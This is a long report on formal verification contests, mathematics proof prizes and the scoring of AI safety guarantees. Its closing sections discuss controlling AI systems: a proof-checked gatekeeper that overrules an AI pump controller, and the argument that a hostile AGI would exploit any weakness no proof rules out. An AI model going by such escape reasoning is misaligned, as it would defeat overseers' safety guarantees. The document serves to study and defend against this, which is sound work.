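| SMT-COMP | Can this formula be satisfied? | Yes, no or unknown | Known answers, or agreement between solvers | An error mark, which counted before everything else in earlier editions |
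| VerifyThis | Formalise, write and verify a small program | Code, specification and proof | Expert judges | No fixed deduction |
| VNN-COMP | Does this neural network have this property? | Holds, or a counterexample | Running the counterexample | 15 times the reward |

### SV-COMP and its witnesses

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) has run every year since 2012. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports 36,402 C tasks and 1,731 Java tasks in the 2026 edition. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. The six C properties include memory safety, termination, and the absence of integer overflows. A verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time per task and runs without human help.

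It can answer "true" (the program has the property), answer "false" (it doesn't), or give up. Along with most answers it must submit a witness, a file of evidence that other tools can check. Take this program, where the property is that `reach_error` never runs:

```c
int main() {
    unsigned int n = input(), i = 0, s = 0;
    while (i < n) { i++; s += 2; }
    if (s % 2 == 1) reach_error();
}
```

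The right answer is "true", and a useful correctness witness would give the loop invariant "`s` is even". The organisers then run validators, separate tools that try to confirm the witness. A validator can check that `s` is even at the start, that each pass of the loop keeps it even, and that an even `s` cannot trigger the error. If the loop added 3 instead of 2, the right answer would be "false", and the violation witness would describe a run that reaches the error, such as the one where `n` is 1. A validator would retrace that run.

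| Answer | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| True (claim of safety) | +2 | −32 |
| False (claim of a flaw) | +1 | −16 |

A verifier earns these points only if its answer matches the expected one and, where the rules require a witness, at least one validator confirms it. A right answer with an unconfirmed witness earns nothing. In the largest group of C categories, which ask whether a program can reach a given function, the runner-up ESBMC-kind gave no wrong answers. But validators failed to confirm about a quarter of its right answers (2,456), which may have kept it from first place.

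Witness validation is weaker than proof checking, because a validator is usually a large verification tool that may have to redo much of the reasoning. The two highest-ranked verifiers for C, UAutomizer and CPAchecker, also took part as validators. Validators can be wrong, and UAutomizer confirmed 11 correctness witnesses that were counted as incorrect. The organisers settle many of these cases by a vote among the validators, however, so the count is not fully objective. For 2026 the organisers cut the time limit for validating a correctness witness from 15 minutes to five, to favour witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task.

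SV-COMP has no correctness witnesses for some tasks, including memory safety and reachability in programs with arrays, floating-point numbers or heap-allocated data. On these tasks, a verifier that answers "true" earns 2 points if that matches the expected answer, without providing any evidence. Most of the C flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge violated memory safety, so SV-COMP requires no proof for the kind of guarantee that would have been most useful in DARPA's contest.

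This scoring works only because somebody already knows the answers. Participants can dispute a task during the contest, and the organisers leave out any task they had to change late. The organisers note that C and Java lack a clear formal definition of what programs mean. In 2026 they tried out 254 tasks in SV-LIB, a new format that has such a definition.

### When does a claim pay?

The point values tell a team how sure it should be before it lets its verifier answer. Suppose a claim of safety is right with probability p. Its expected value is

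```
2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32
```

which is positive only if p is above 32/34, or about 94.1%. The threshold for claiming a flaw is the same, because 16/17 equals 32/34. If validators confirm only three quarters of a tool's right answers, as with ESBMC-kind, the expected reward falls to 1.5 points and the threshold rises to 32/33.5, about 95.5%. Giving up scores zero, so a tool that is 90% sure should stay silent.

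The AI Cyber Challenge's accuracy multiplier penalized errors far less severely. The table compares what an entrant would earn at different levels of accuracy. The VNN-COMP column uses that contest's values of +10 and −150.

| Share of claims that are right | SV-COMP, 100 claims of safety | VNN-COMP, 100 claims | AI Cyber Challenge, share of points kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 166 | 840 | over 99.99% |
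| 95% | 30 | 200 | over 99.99% |
| 90% | −140 | −600 | 99.99% |
| 50% | −1,500 | −7,000 | 94% |

Part of the difference is justified. Anyone can run a proof of vulnerability, so a bad one is soon exposed and wastes little time, whereas a false claim of safety may persuade people to stop looking for the flaw. But a patch in the AI Cyber Challenge was also a kind of safety claim, since the team was in effect telling a maintainer that the flaw was gone. The winner, Team Atlanta, had 31 accurate patches out of 37. At SV-COMP's rates for safety claims, the 31 would have earned 62 points and the other six would have lost 192.

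SV-COMP's leading tools rarely give wrong answers. UAutomizer, which won the overall C category, scored on 16,550 tasks and gave ten wrong answers. CPAchecker scored on 21,632 tasks and gave four wrong answers, but it came second because a proof earns twice as many points as finding a flaw, and because the organisers weight categories so that a small one counts as much as a large one.

Verifiers still make errors despite the penalty. A new verifier called iekke gave 66 wrong answers on concurrent programs but came third in that category. Before weighting, it lost about 1,400 points for these errors, more than the 1,202 by which it trailed the winner. JBMC, which won the Java category, made 13 wrong claims of safety.

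The AI Cyber Challenge and SV-COMP score very differently, as the static analysis tool Infer shows. Theori used Infer in the AI Cyber Challenge, where its false alarms did little harm because language models filtered them out. In SV-COMP, Infer scored −131,447 in one group of categories. The organisers ran it without support from its developers, so a team could probably have scored higher with it, but a tool designed to flag possible bugs would do badly under these rules anyway.

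High penalties also leave many tasks unsolved. In the reachability group, the best verifier solved 8,053 of 14,375 tasks, or 56%. It is hard to say whether that is progress, because the tasks change every year. The contest's clearer achievements are a public library of tasks, common formats for witnesses, and archived versions of the tools. Participation has also grown to a record 74 verifiers, although 29 of them had no active team. Money does not explain this growth, since the only cash prizes Beyer and Strejček mention for 2026 are €5,000 from Huawei for one trial category on concurrent programs.

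### SMT-COMP: the solvers underneath

Most of these verifiers pass their hardest questions to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, the kind that symbolic execution uses. The solver's input is a logical formula about numbers, arrays or bits. SMT-COMP has compared these solvers since 2005.

To show that the patched `lookup` function from the first section never reads outside its 256-entry table, a verifier sends the solver a typical query: is there a value of `i` that passes the check (`i < 256`) but still lies outside the table (`i ≥ 256`)? The answer is "unsat", meaning that no such value exists. If the solver wrongly returned "unsat" for a flawed function, the verifier would report that function as safe. SMT-COMP therefore partly tests software that other verification tools rely on. SMTInterpol (2026), an entrant's description of its own solver, mentions that the SV-COMP winners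 from 2016 to 2025 used the solver.

Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, set out the rules. In the main track a solver has 20 minutes to answer "sat", "unsat" or "unknown". Two further tracks ask for evidence:

- In the model-validation track, the solver must back up a "sat" answer with actual values, and a separate program substitutes them into the formula.
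- In the unsat-core track, it must name a smaller set of conditions that already contradict each other. If the formula also required `key` to equal 3141592653, that condition would be irrelevant, and a solver would earn a point for leaving it out.

The first kind of evidence is easy to check. For the second, the organisers run other solvers on the smaller set and accept that set if more solvers answer "unsat" than "sat". They use only solvers that made no errors in the same division of the main track. SMT-COMP (2025) changed the rules so that a core no solver can verify earns no points.

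In the main track, a solver does not have to prove an "unsat" answer. The organisers compare it with the known status of the formula. If nobody knows the status, they count the answer as correct unless two otherwise reliable solvers disagree, in which case they drop the formula. A solver would therefore get credit for a wrong answer if no rival could solve the formula.

A wrong answer earns an error mark and no points. In earlier editions the organisers compared error marks first, so a solver with one wrong answer in a division finished below every solver with none, however many formulas it had solved. No fixed level of confidence makes a risky answer worthwhile under such a rule, because the solver could lose the division by trying for one more formula that might gain it a place.

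The SAT Competition, for solvers that handle only true-or-false variables, goes further. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas et al., 2025) reports that a solver must log a proof of every "unsat" answer, and that the instance counts as unsolved if the proof checker runs out of time. The organisers disqualify a solver that returns a wrong set of values or answers "unsat" for a formula with a known solution. Proofs are harder to standardise for SMT because the formulas mix several kinds of mathematics, but some SMT solvers still produce them. SMTInterpol's competition version checks its own proofs and models before answering, except for "sat" answers in logics with quantifiers.

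Progress in SMT-COMP is mainly visible in which formulas solvers can handle within the time limit. The organisers keep removing formulas that every solver has solved in under a second. They have also had to cut the number of formulas, because the 2025 contest used almost ten years of processor time. In 2026 a team from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology won the bit-vector division of the 64-core track with Bitwuzllob, which combines an existing solver with software for parallel computing. KIT (2026) describes the margin as wide, but this is the winners' own account.

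### VerifyThis: people writing the specification

VerifyThis contestants have to write the specification themselves, whereas SV-COMP and SMT-COMP supply the property or the formula. The contest has taken place nearly every year since 2011 and consists of three 90-minute challenges. The 2026 edition in Turin presented the problems in ordinary language and pseudocode. Contestants formalised the requirements, wrote a program and proved that it met them, in any language and with any tool. According to the VerifyThis *Participation* page, the 2025 contest limited teams to two people and set aside a second day to discuss and evaluate the solutions.

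Experts judge the entries because no program can decide whether a formal specification matches a problem stated in English. As in VeriContest, a verifier will accept a valid proof of a weaker property than the problem requires, so the judges have to compare each specification with the problem. The contest had 24 teams, and the criteria included correctness and completeness, according to the French laboratory LMF, whose members won the main prize (LMF, 2026).

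Judging by hand keeps VerifyThis small, and it produces prizes instead of a score that could be compared across years. This suits the contest's stated aims of bringing people together and evaluating how usable the tools are. VerifyThis is also the only one of the four contests with a prize for AI assistance. In 2026 the award for the most impressive use of AI went to NaginAI, a one-person entry, according to VerifyThis' *Latest Awards*, while the two-person team The Steelmakers won overall.

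### VNN-COMP: claims about neural networks

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, began in 2020 and is the closest of the four to a contest on AI safety. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the 2025 edition, with 25 benchmarks and seven ranked tools. A task consists of a trained network, a time limit and a property. The property describes a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Many are about robustness:

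```
for every image x' in which each colour value is within ε of image x:
    network(x') gives the same label as network(x)
```

A tool reports either that the property holds or that it fails, and in the second case it must supply an input that violates the property. Either answer earns 10 points if correct and loses 150 if incorrect. A timeout scores zero, so answering raises a tool's expected score only if the answer has more than a 150/160 chance, about 93.8%, of being correct.

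Most of the best tools now use bound propagation with branch and bound. Take a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

```
a = max(0, x)      b = max(0, −x)      y = a + b
```

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. Working forward through the network, a tool calculates that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it doesn't account for the fact that a and b can't both be large. The tool then splits the problem at x = 0. When x is positive, b is 0 and y is at most 1, and when x is negative, a is 0 and y is also at most 1. The property therefore holds for every x. Real tools use tighter bounds and graphics processors, but the number of branches can double with each hidden unit they split.

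This is why network size matters so much. The networks Kaulen and colleagues list range from 275 to 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input dimensions | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | A controller keeps a model of a small drone stable |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | A classifier gives the right label to slightly reworded sentences |
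| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice for avoiding aircraft collisions follows set rules |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives tiny changes to every pixel |
| CIFAR100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The label survives small changes to the image |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | The label survives changes to one or more pixels |

The parameter count overstates the methods' reach. Some of the VGGNet16 tasks allow only a single pixel to change, which makes them much easier than the network's size suggests. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The ViT benchmark uses two transformers cut down to two or three layers, and they label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16 and about two million times as many as the ViT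 networks.

The properties are also narrow. A robustness proof shows that the label stays the same for inputs near one image, which doesn't help if the label was wrong. The drone benchmark covers a whole region of states, but its model of how the drone moves is a small neural network trained to imitate the physics, so the guarantee holds only relative to that learned model.

safeNLP comes closest to language. One of its two datasets concerns people asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the network to be verified is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The proof covers a box around the numbers for some generated rewordings. It does not cover every way of asking the question, and some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence. Extending the contest towards AI safety would therefore mean changing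 the properties as well as the size of the networks, a question for a later section.

### Catching a wrong answer when nobody knows the right one

Nobody knows the answer to most VNN-COMP tasks in advance, so a tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample to prove it. The organisers run the counterexample through the network with a standard program, ignoring the output the tool reported, and check whether the result breaks the property. If it does, every tool that reported that the property holds was wrong. If no tool produces a working counterexample, the organisers accept that the property holds.

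No one checks that claim in any other way, so a tool can score points without proving anything. SobolBox, which finished last in 2025, samples many inputs, improves the most promising ones and looks for a violation. If it finds none, it may report that the property holds, an answer its own description calls "high-confidence but unsound". This is testing, yet the organisers credited SobolBox with 1,122 such answers in the regular track, the third-highest number of any tool. In total it gave 1,439 right answers and 55 wrong ones, an error rate of 3.7%, which is below the 6.25% at which guessing stops gaining points on average.

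The effect is easy to calculate. Let q be the chance that a claim is wrong, and d the chance that somebody exposes a wrong claim. A wrong claim that nobody exposes still earns 10 points, so the expected value of a claim is

```
10(1 − q) + 10q(1 − d) − 150qd = 10 − 160qd
```

and it pays whenever q × d is below 1/16. If rivals expose every wrong claim, a tool can afford to be wrong 6.25% of the time. If they expose half, it can be wrong 12.5% of the time, and if they expose a quarter, 25%. A harsh penalty is only as good as the search for counterexamples behind it. A contest that required checkable proofs would not need to estimate d at all, because a claim without a valid proof would earn nothing.

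The 2025 results also depended on how the scoring treated rounding errors. Different hardware rounds fractions differently, and a counterexample that violated a property on a team's machine sometimes failed to do so on the organisers'. So Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings, one strict and one that accepted counterexamples within a millionth of a violation. Under the looser rule, SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437, and the tools in fifth and sixth place swapped positions. The organisers have asked for a discussion of how to handle this in future.

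SobolBox's total fell only from 593 to 529, although 437 errors at 150 points each should have erased all its points. This is probably because a tool's score on any one benchmark could not drop below zero. That would weaken the penalty considerably, because a tool whose score on a benchmark was already zero could keep guessing on it without losing more points.

The organisers do know the correct answers for two benchmarks. Every task in SoundnessBench contains a counterexample that its designers hid from standard search methods, so a tool that reports the property holds almost certainly has a bug. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles with known solutions into small networks. A contest on harder guarantees would need tasks with known answers like these, unless it could require proofs.

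### Tuning to the benchmark

A tool can do well in any of these contests just by being good at the contest's own problems. SV-COMP is the most vulnerable to this because teams can resubmit their verifiers repeatedly during a training phase, see the results on the public tasks, and then face largely the same tasks in the final evaluation. SMT-COMP draws a random sample from a public library and scrambles each formula so that a solver can't recognise it by its wording. The rules treat relying on such recognition as cheating. The random seed combines numbers supplied by the entrants with an opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index, so the organisers can't pick a sample that suits a favourite. To guard against small tweaks to another team's work, SMT-COMP lets a solver built on another team's win a division only if it beats the original by at least 10% on a measure that combines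 speed and problems solved.

In VNN-COMP, teams choose their settings before the organisers release the final test sets, so they cannot tune to the exact tasks. But they know the benchmarks, and several adapt to them. NNV's team tailors its method to each benchmark, and PyRAT's team selects different modes for different problems. A practitioner with a new network would have no such settings to copy. NeuralSAT came second, and its developers state that it needs no tuning, so tuning is evidently not essential to a high score.

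Entrants also choose the benchmarks by voting, and a benchmark counts towards the main ranking if at least half of the entrants vote for it. The team behind α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, proposed or helped to propose seven of the 25. For three of these, the team removed the tasks that a basic version of its own method could already solve. This makes the benchmarks harder but also shapes them around one approach, so a method with different strengths would have fewer chances to show those strengths. There is no sign that this decided the result, since α,β-CROWN gave no wrong answers and solved more tasks than any rival.

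The scores are a poor measure of progress, because the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points whether it solves every task or a tenth of them. ACAS Xu allows a rough comparison over time. The first verification runs on it took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas tools in 2025 had 116 seconds per task. Kaulen and colleagues want to add benchmarks that stay the same from year to year, reduce tuning, and test more rigorously for false claims. In the longer term, they want to require tools to submit proofs when they report that a property holds.

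## What do formal mathematics prizes show about mechanically checkable answers?

Mathematics contests show that a computer can check a proof without an answer key, even when the proof's author isn't trusted. The result is only as reliable as the formal statement of the problem, which people still have to write or review. AI systems have improved so quickly at mathematics that by October 2026 mathematicians were receiving more machine-written proofs than they could read.

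### Why a proof makes a good contest entry

A contest for formal proofs needs only a precise statement of each problem and a proof checker, which applies the same rules to every entry. By contrast, DARPA needed rivals' attacks to test a patch, and most verification contests need tasks with known answers.

The organisers can therefore set unsolved problems and publish them in advance. They also don't need heavy penalties for wrong answers, because someone who submits a thousand bad proofs only wastes computing time.

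### Prizes for proofs, prizes for answers, and grants

The *IMO Grand Challenge*, which Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research and others proposed in 2019, was to build an AI system that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for school students. According to Quanta Magazine, Selsam saw Olympiad problems as the hardest that clever people can learn to solve fairly reliably. To avoid arguments about marking, the founders proposed that the system receive each problem in Lean and reply with a Lean proof that Lean's kernel could check within ten minutes. There was no partial credit, and developers had to release their systems publicly.

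The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, runs its progress rounds on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Entrants' models solve hidden problems whose answers are whole numbers, and a script compares each number with an answer key. In *Math Test?*, a team from NVIDIA describes winning $262,144 in one round. A forum post in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025) lists prizes of about $270,000 for first place in the third round and about $1.59 million for a score of 47 out of 50. By 1 December 2025 the leading entry had scored 38. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who advises the AIMO Prize, replied that the contest had nothing to do with Lean.

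Scoring only final answers makes a contest easy to enter, because entrants don't have to learn a formal language. But a model can get the right number from a wrong argument, and the organisers have to know the answers and keep the problems secret. The method also doesn't suit yes-or-no questions, such as whether a system is safe, because a random guess would be right half the time.

Other funders pay for research and tools instead of results. The AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy set up with money from XTX Markets, gives grants for work such as datasets and proof software. DARPA's Exponentiating Mathematics programme pays research teams to build an AI collaborator for mathematicians. Grants make sense for work such as a library of definitions, because a proof checker cannot measure how useful a definition is.

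### From a silver medal to full marks

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean, solved three of the four, including that year's hardest problem. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that AlphaProof practised on some 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had produced from about a million problems. The two systems took two to three days, while human contestants get nine hours.

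A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard with general-purpose models that wrote their solutions in ordinary prose. According to a Reuters report on GDN Online, the IMO's committee graded Google's solutions, while OpenAI did not officially enter and had three outside medallists grade its solutions. Neither result met the terms of the IMO Grand Challenge. In *gdm claims gold medal*, a discussion among Lean users, Thaman (2025) noted that Google's model was proprietary, and another user added that it had not used Lean.

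Formal systems did equally well that year. Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that combines a search for Lean proofs with informal reasoning and a separate geometry solver. The company's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* stresses that nobody had to check the proofs by hand. Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the company's prover solved, in Lean, all 12 problems of the Putnam, a hard contest for university students, and finished eight within the exam time.

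In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at the Olympiad, according to The Straits Times' *AI scores 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four more models and reported a perfect score for each. Only Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) reports that AI agents marked those models' answers, so these scores are much weaker evidence than the official ones.

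| Result | Score | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, IMO 2024 | 4 of 6 problems | Lean, for AlphaProof's three |
| Google DeepMind, IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems | IMO graders |
| OpenAI, IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems | Three outside medallists |
| Harmonic, IMO 2025 | Gold-medal level | Lean |
| Axiom Math, Putnam 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | Lean |
| Huawei and Xiaohongshu, IMO 2026 | 42 of 42 points | IMO graders |
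| Das's test of four models, IMO 2026 | 42 of 42 points | AI agents |
| OpenAI, research results, October 2026 | 372 families of results | Lean for about 42% of the main results, OpenAI alone for the rest at release |

Requiring Lean proofs made little difference to the reliability of the official results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because the contest already has expert graders and only six problems. Proof checking matters more when there are too many proofs for experts to read.

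### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI moved from contest problems to research problems in 2026. In February it published attempts at the ten First Proof problems, which are research questions written by specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the attempts were hard to check without expert review. At least five were probably right, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, but experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about.

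In August OpenAI released ten results on long-standing open problems, this time with Lean proofs. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's account, in which the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean. In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and are the subject of a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that formalising and verifying the argument took a further 17 hours.

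On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It had given an internal model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and OpenAI has promised more.

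OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others. Formalising the work first would have caught this kind of mistake, because a proof checker would reject a proof that depended on a sign error. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

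Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the more than half without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model is bad at.

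Human mathematicians make undetected mistakes too. While formalising a published proof about finite groups, engineers at Axiom Math found counterexamples to one of its claims. The theorem has other valid proofs, and the company's new argument avoids the false step.

A proof checker does not test whether a result is new or important. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of the results by Astra, the OpenAI model behind the August release, combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers. A mathematics prize that rewards discovery therefore still needs expert judges, even if every entry is in Lean. This limitation would matter less in a safety contest, because a proof that a system is safe is just as useful if the method is old.

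### Does the formal statement mean what the problem meant?

A formal mathematical statement, like a program specification, can differ from what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is therefore false for Lean's natural numbers, although it is true of ordinary subtraction. A prover could then disprove the formal version of a problem even though the intended statement is true.

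The informal problem may also be ambiguous. Problem 124 in an online catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős concerns sums of powers. Choose several different bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. The bases must also satisfy this condition:

```
1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + ... ≥ 1        for 3, 4, 7:   1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1
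```

The answer is yes if 1, which is any base to the power 0, counts as a power, and no if it doesn't. The bases 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 satisfy the condition, since the sum is about 1.02. Apart from 1, all their powers are even, so without 1 the sums of their powers can never be odd. A 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues ruled out such cases by requiring that the bases have no common factor, and asked a harder question in which small powers cannot be used. Erdős left out the common-factor requirement when he later repeated the question.

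In late 2025 Harmonic's Aristotle proved the version of the Erdős problem in which 1 counts, and Lean accepted the proof. The short proof did not settle the harder question in the 1996 paper. No proof checker could have detected this, because the difference between the two versions lay in what Erdős meant.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof raised a similar question in public. The Next Web describes the published result as narrower than the announcement, and OpenAI said it would not claim the Millennium Prize. Anyone can use the Lean proof to confirm the theorem OpenAI stated, but someone has to read the Millennium problem to decide whether the theorem matches it.

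Automatic translation is not yet reliable enough, judging by the published evidence. The system that produced AlphaProof's training statements correctly translated only 60% of a representative set of Olympiad problems on the first try, though it did better on algebra (81%) and number theory (77%). Such errors do little harm in training, because a prover can still learn from proving or refuting an unintended statement, but in a contest they could lead to the wrong entrant winning a prize. Axiom Math's prover also translates problems into Lean itself, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), so its users still need to compare the translation with the original.

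Some problems leave room for cheating even when their formal translation is correct. Myers (2025) published Lean versions of that year's Olympiad problems in *IMO 2025 problem statements* and noted that all five non-geometry problems asked contestants to determine something. If a problem asks for all whole numbers n with some property, an entrant could answer "the set of all n with that property" and prove in one line that this is correct. The checker would accept it, so someone has to decide which forms of answer count.

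Organisers have several ways to reduce these risks:

- **Everyone proves the same statement.** Myers argued that entrants who wrote their own Lean versions, without agreeing on a common one, would deserve criticism for evading comparison. *IMO Lean formalization conventions* warns that separate versions could introduce bias.
- **People review the statement before anyone tries to prove it.** On the leaderboard run by Lean, reviewers examine each new problem, and a program called Comparator then checks the solutions.
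- **Software compares the entry with the original.** Comparator checks that a solution proves the theorem as set and adds no forbidden axioms. Axiom Math used a similar tool, SafeVerify, for its Putnam proofs, according to Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*.

Mechanical checking doesn't remove the need for a careful reader, but it leaves much less to read. OpenAI's ten results in August filled 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. To know what had been proved, a mathematician who trusted the checker would need to read only the statements of the ten theorems and the definitions they use.

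### What carries over to AI safety

The main advantage carries over to a safety contest, whose organisers would not need to know in advance which systems were safe. They should also accept disproofs, since some systems will lack the property in question. The benchmarks of program proofs showed that writing such proofs is no longer an obvious obstacle for short, well-specified programs.

Mathematics has the advantage of agreed definitions. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contains thousands of them, including those of prime numbers and continuous functions. The Lean leaderboard mostly accepts problems that entrants can state with Mathlib and perhaps a page of preparation. No comparable library exists for describing AI systems, their environments and the harms to be ruled out.

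Mistakes in the statement would also be more dangerous in AI safety than in mathematics. When Aristotle proved the easier version of Problem 124, mathematicians lost nothing and learned that the question had been unclear. If a company proved the wrong statement about an AI system, people might rely on the system for something the proof did not cover. Reviewers of a safety contest would therefore have to check each statement at least as carefully as judges of mathematics prizes now check proofs.

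### Do such prizes mainly speed up AI?

Some people concerned about AI risk object that mathematics prizes draw talented researchers into work on AI capabilities. They argue that better mathematical reasoning makes AI systems more powerful in general, while its use for safety guarantees remains speculative. On this view, researchers should work on the guarantees themselves and use stronger provers when they arrive.

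There is some evidence for the first part of this. NVIDIA used data and techniques from its winning AIMO entry to train Llama Nemotron Ultra, a general language model. In an early post on formal mathematics, OpenAI researchers said they hoped their work would encourage progress towards the IMO Grand Challenge, so the challenge was evidently a target for a company that also builds general-purpose models.

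Defenders of the prizes reply that guarantees for complex systems need provers far better than those of a few years ago, so improving provers is part of safety work. They also point out that engineers already use related methods to check real systems, so the benefits are less speculative than critics suggest.

The results of 2025 and 2026 weaken the objection, but they also weaken the case for a new prize of this kind. Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level with general-purpose models, and OpenAI later produced hundreds of research results. A prize of one or two million dollars is unlikely to have much effect on companies of that size, and paying people to build a better general prover would add little to what these companies are already doing. Prize money would probably do more for safety, and less for capabilities, if it paid for precise statements about AI systems and proofs of them.

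## What would have to be defined before an AI safety guarantee could be scored?

Before a contest could score a safety guarantee about an AI system, someone would have to define what the system must not cause, how its actions affect the world, and what counts as evidence. Mathematics contests already provide a way to check the evidence. The description of the world is the hardest part, because a proof checker cannot test whether a real pump or power grid behaves as described.

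### Three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides "guaranteed safe AI" into three parts. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

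The strongest certificate is a proof that the system never breaks the specification. A weaker one proves that the probability of breaking it is below some number. The weakest only estimates that probability, and the estimate becomes reliable only with enough computation.

The proof about `lookup` in the first section needed no world model beyond the computer, because its specification covered only the function's inputs and outputs. Most harms, such as a crash or a poisoning, happen outside the computer, so a specification that rules them out needs a world model that connects the system's outputs to them.

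Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Fuzzing, which produced much of the success in DARPA's contests, is at levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. They rank world models on a similar scale from 0 to 5, with a trained simulator that nobody can inspect at level 1 and a model that human experts have fully audited at level 3.

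Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim, in *Provably safe systems*, that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, whereas a hostile AGI would very probably find any weakness that no proof rules out. They proposed chips that run code only with a proof that it follows the rules, and DNA synthesis machines that operate only with a proof of safety.

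They expected AI to discover useful algorithms and turn them into ordinary code with proofs attached, while people kept control of the specifications. They did not expect the deployed systems to be neural networks, whose inner workings they considered too messy to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses "provable" to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. Both men also contributed to the more cautious 2024 paper, which accepts bounds on probability and treats guarantees as one line of research among several.

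### A valid proof and an overflowing tank

Suppose an AI system controls a pump that fills a water tank, and the level must never exceed 100 centimetres. Every ten seconds the system decides whether to run the pump for the next ten. It could be a neural network that nobody understands, because a simple program, the gatekeeper, can overrule it:

```
specification:  the level never exceeds 100
world model:    the level starts at 100 or below
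                pump on:   the level rises by at most 20 in ten seconds
                pump off:  the level does not rise
gatekeeper:     if the level is 80 or below, obey the AI system
                otherwise, keep the pump off
```

The proof is short. If the level is at 80 or below when a ten-second period starts, it can reach 100 at most, whatever the AI system asks for. If the level starts above 80, the pump stays off and the level does not rise. So if the level starts a period at 100 or below, it never goes above 100 during that period, and the next period also starts at 100 or below.

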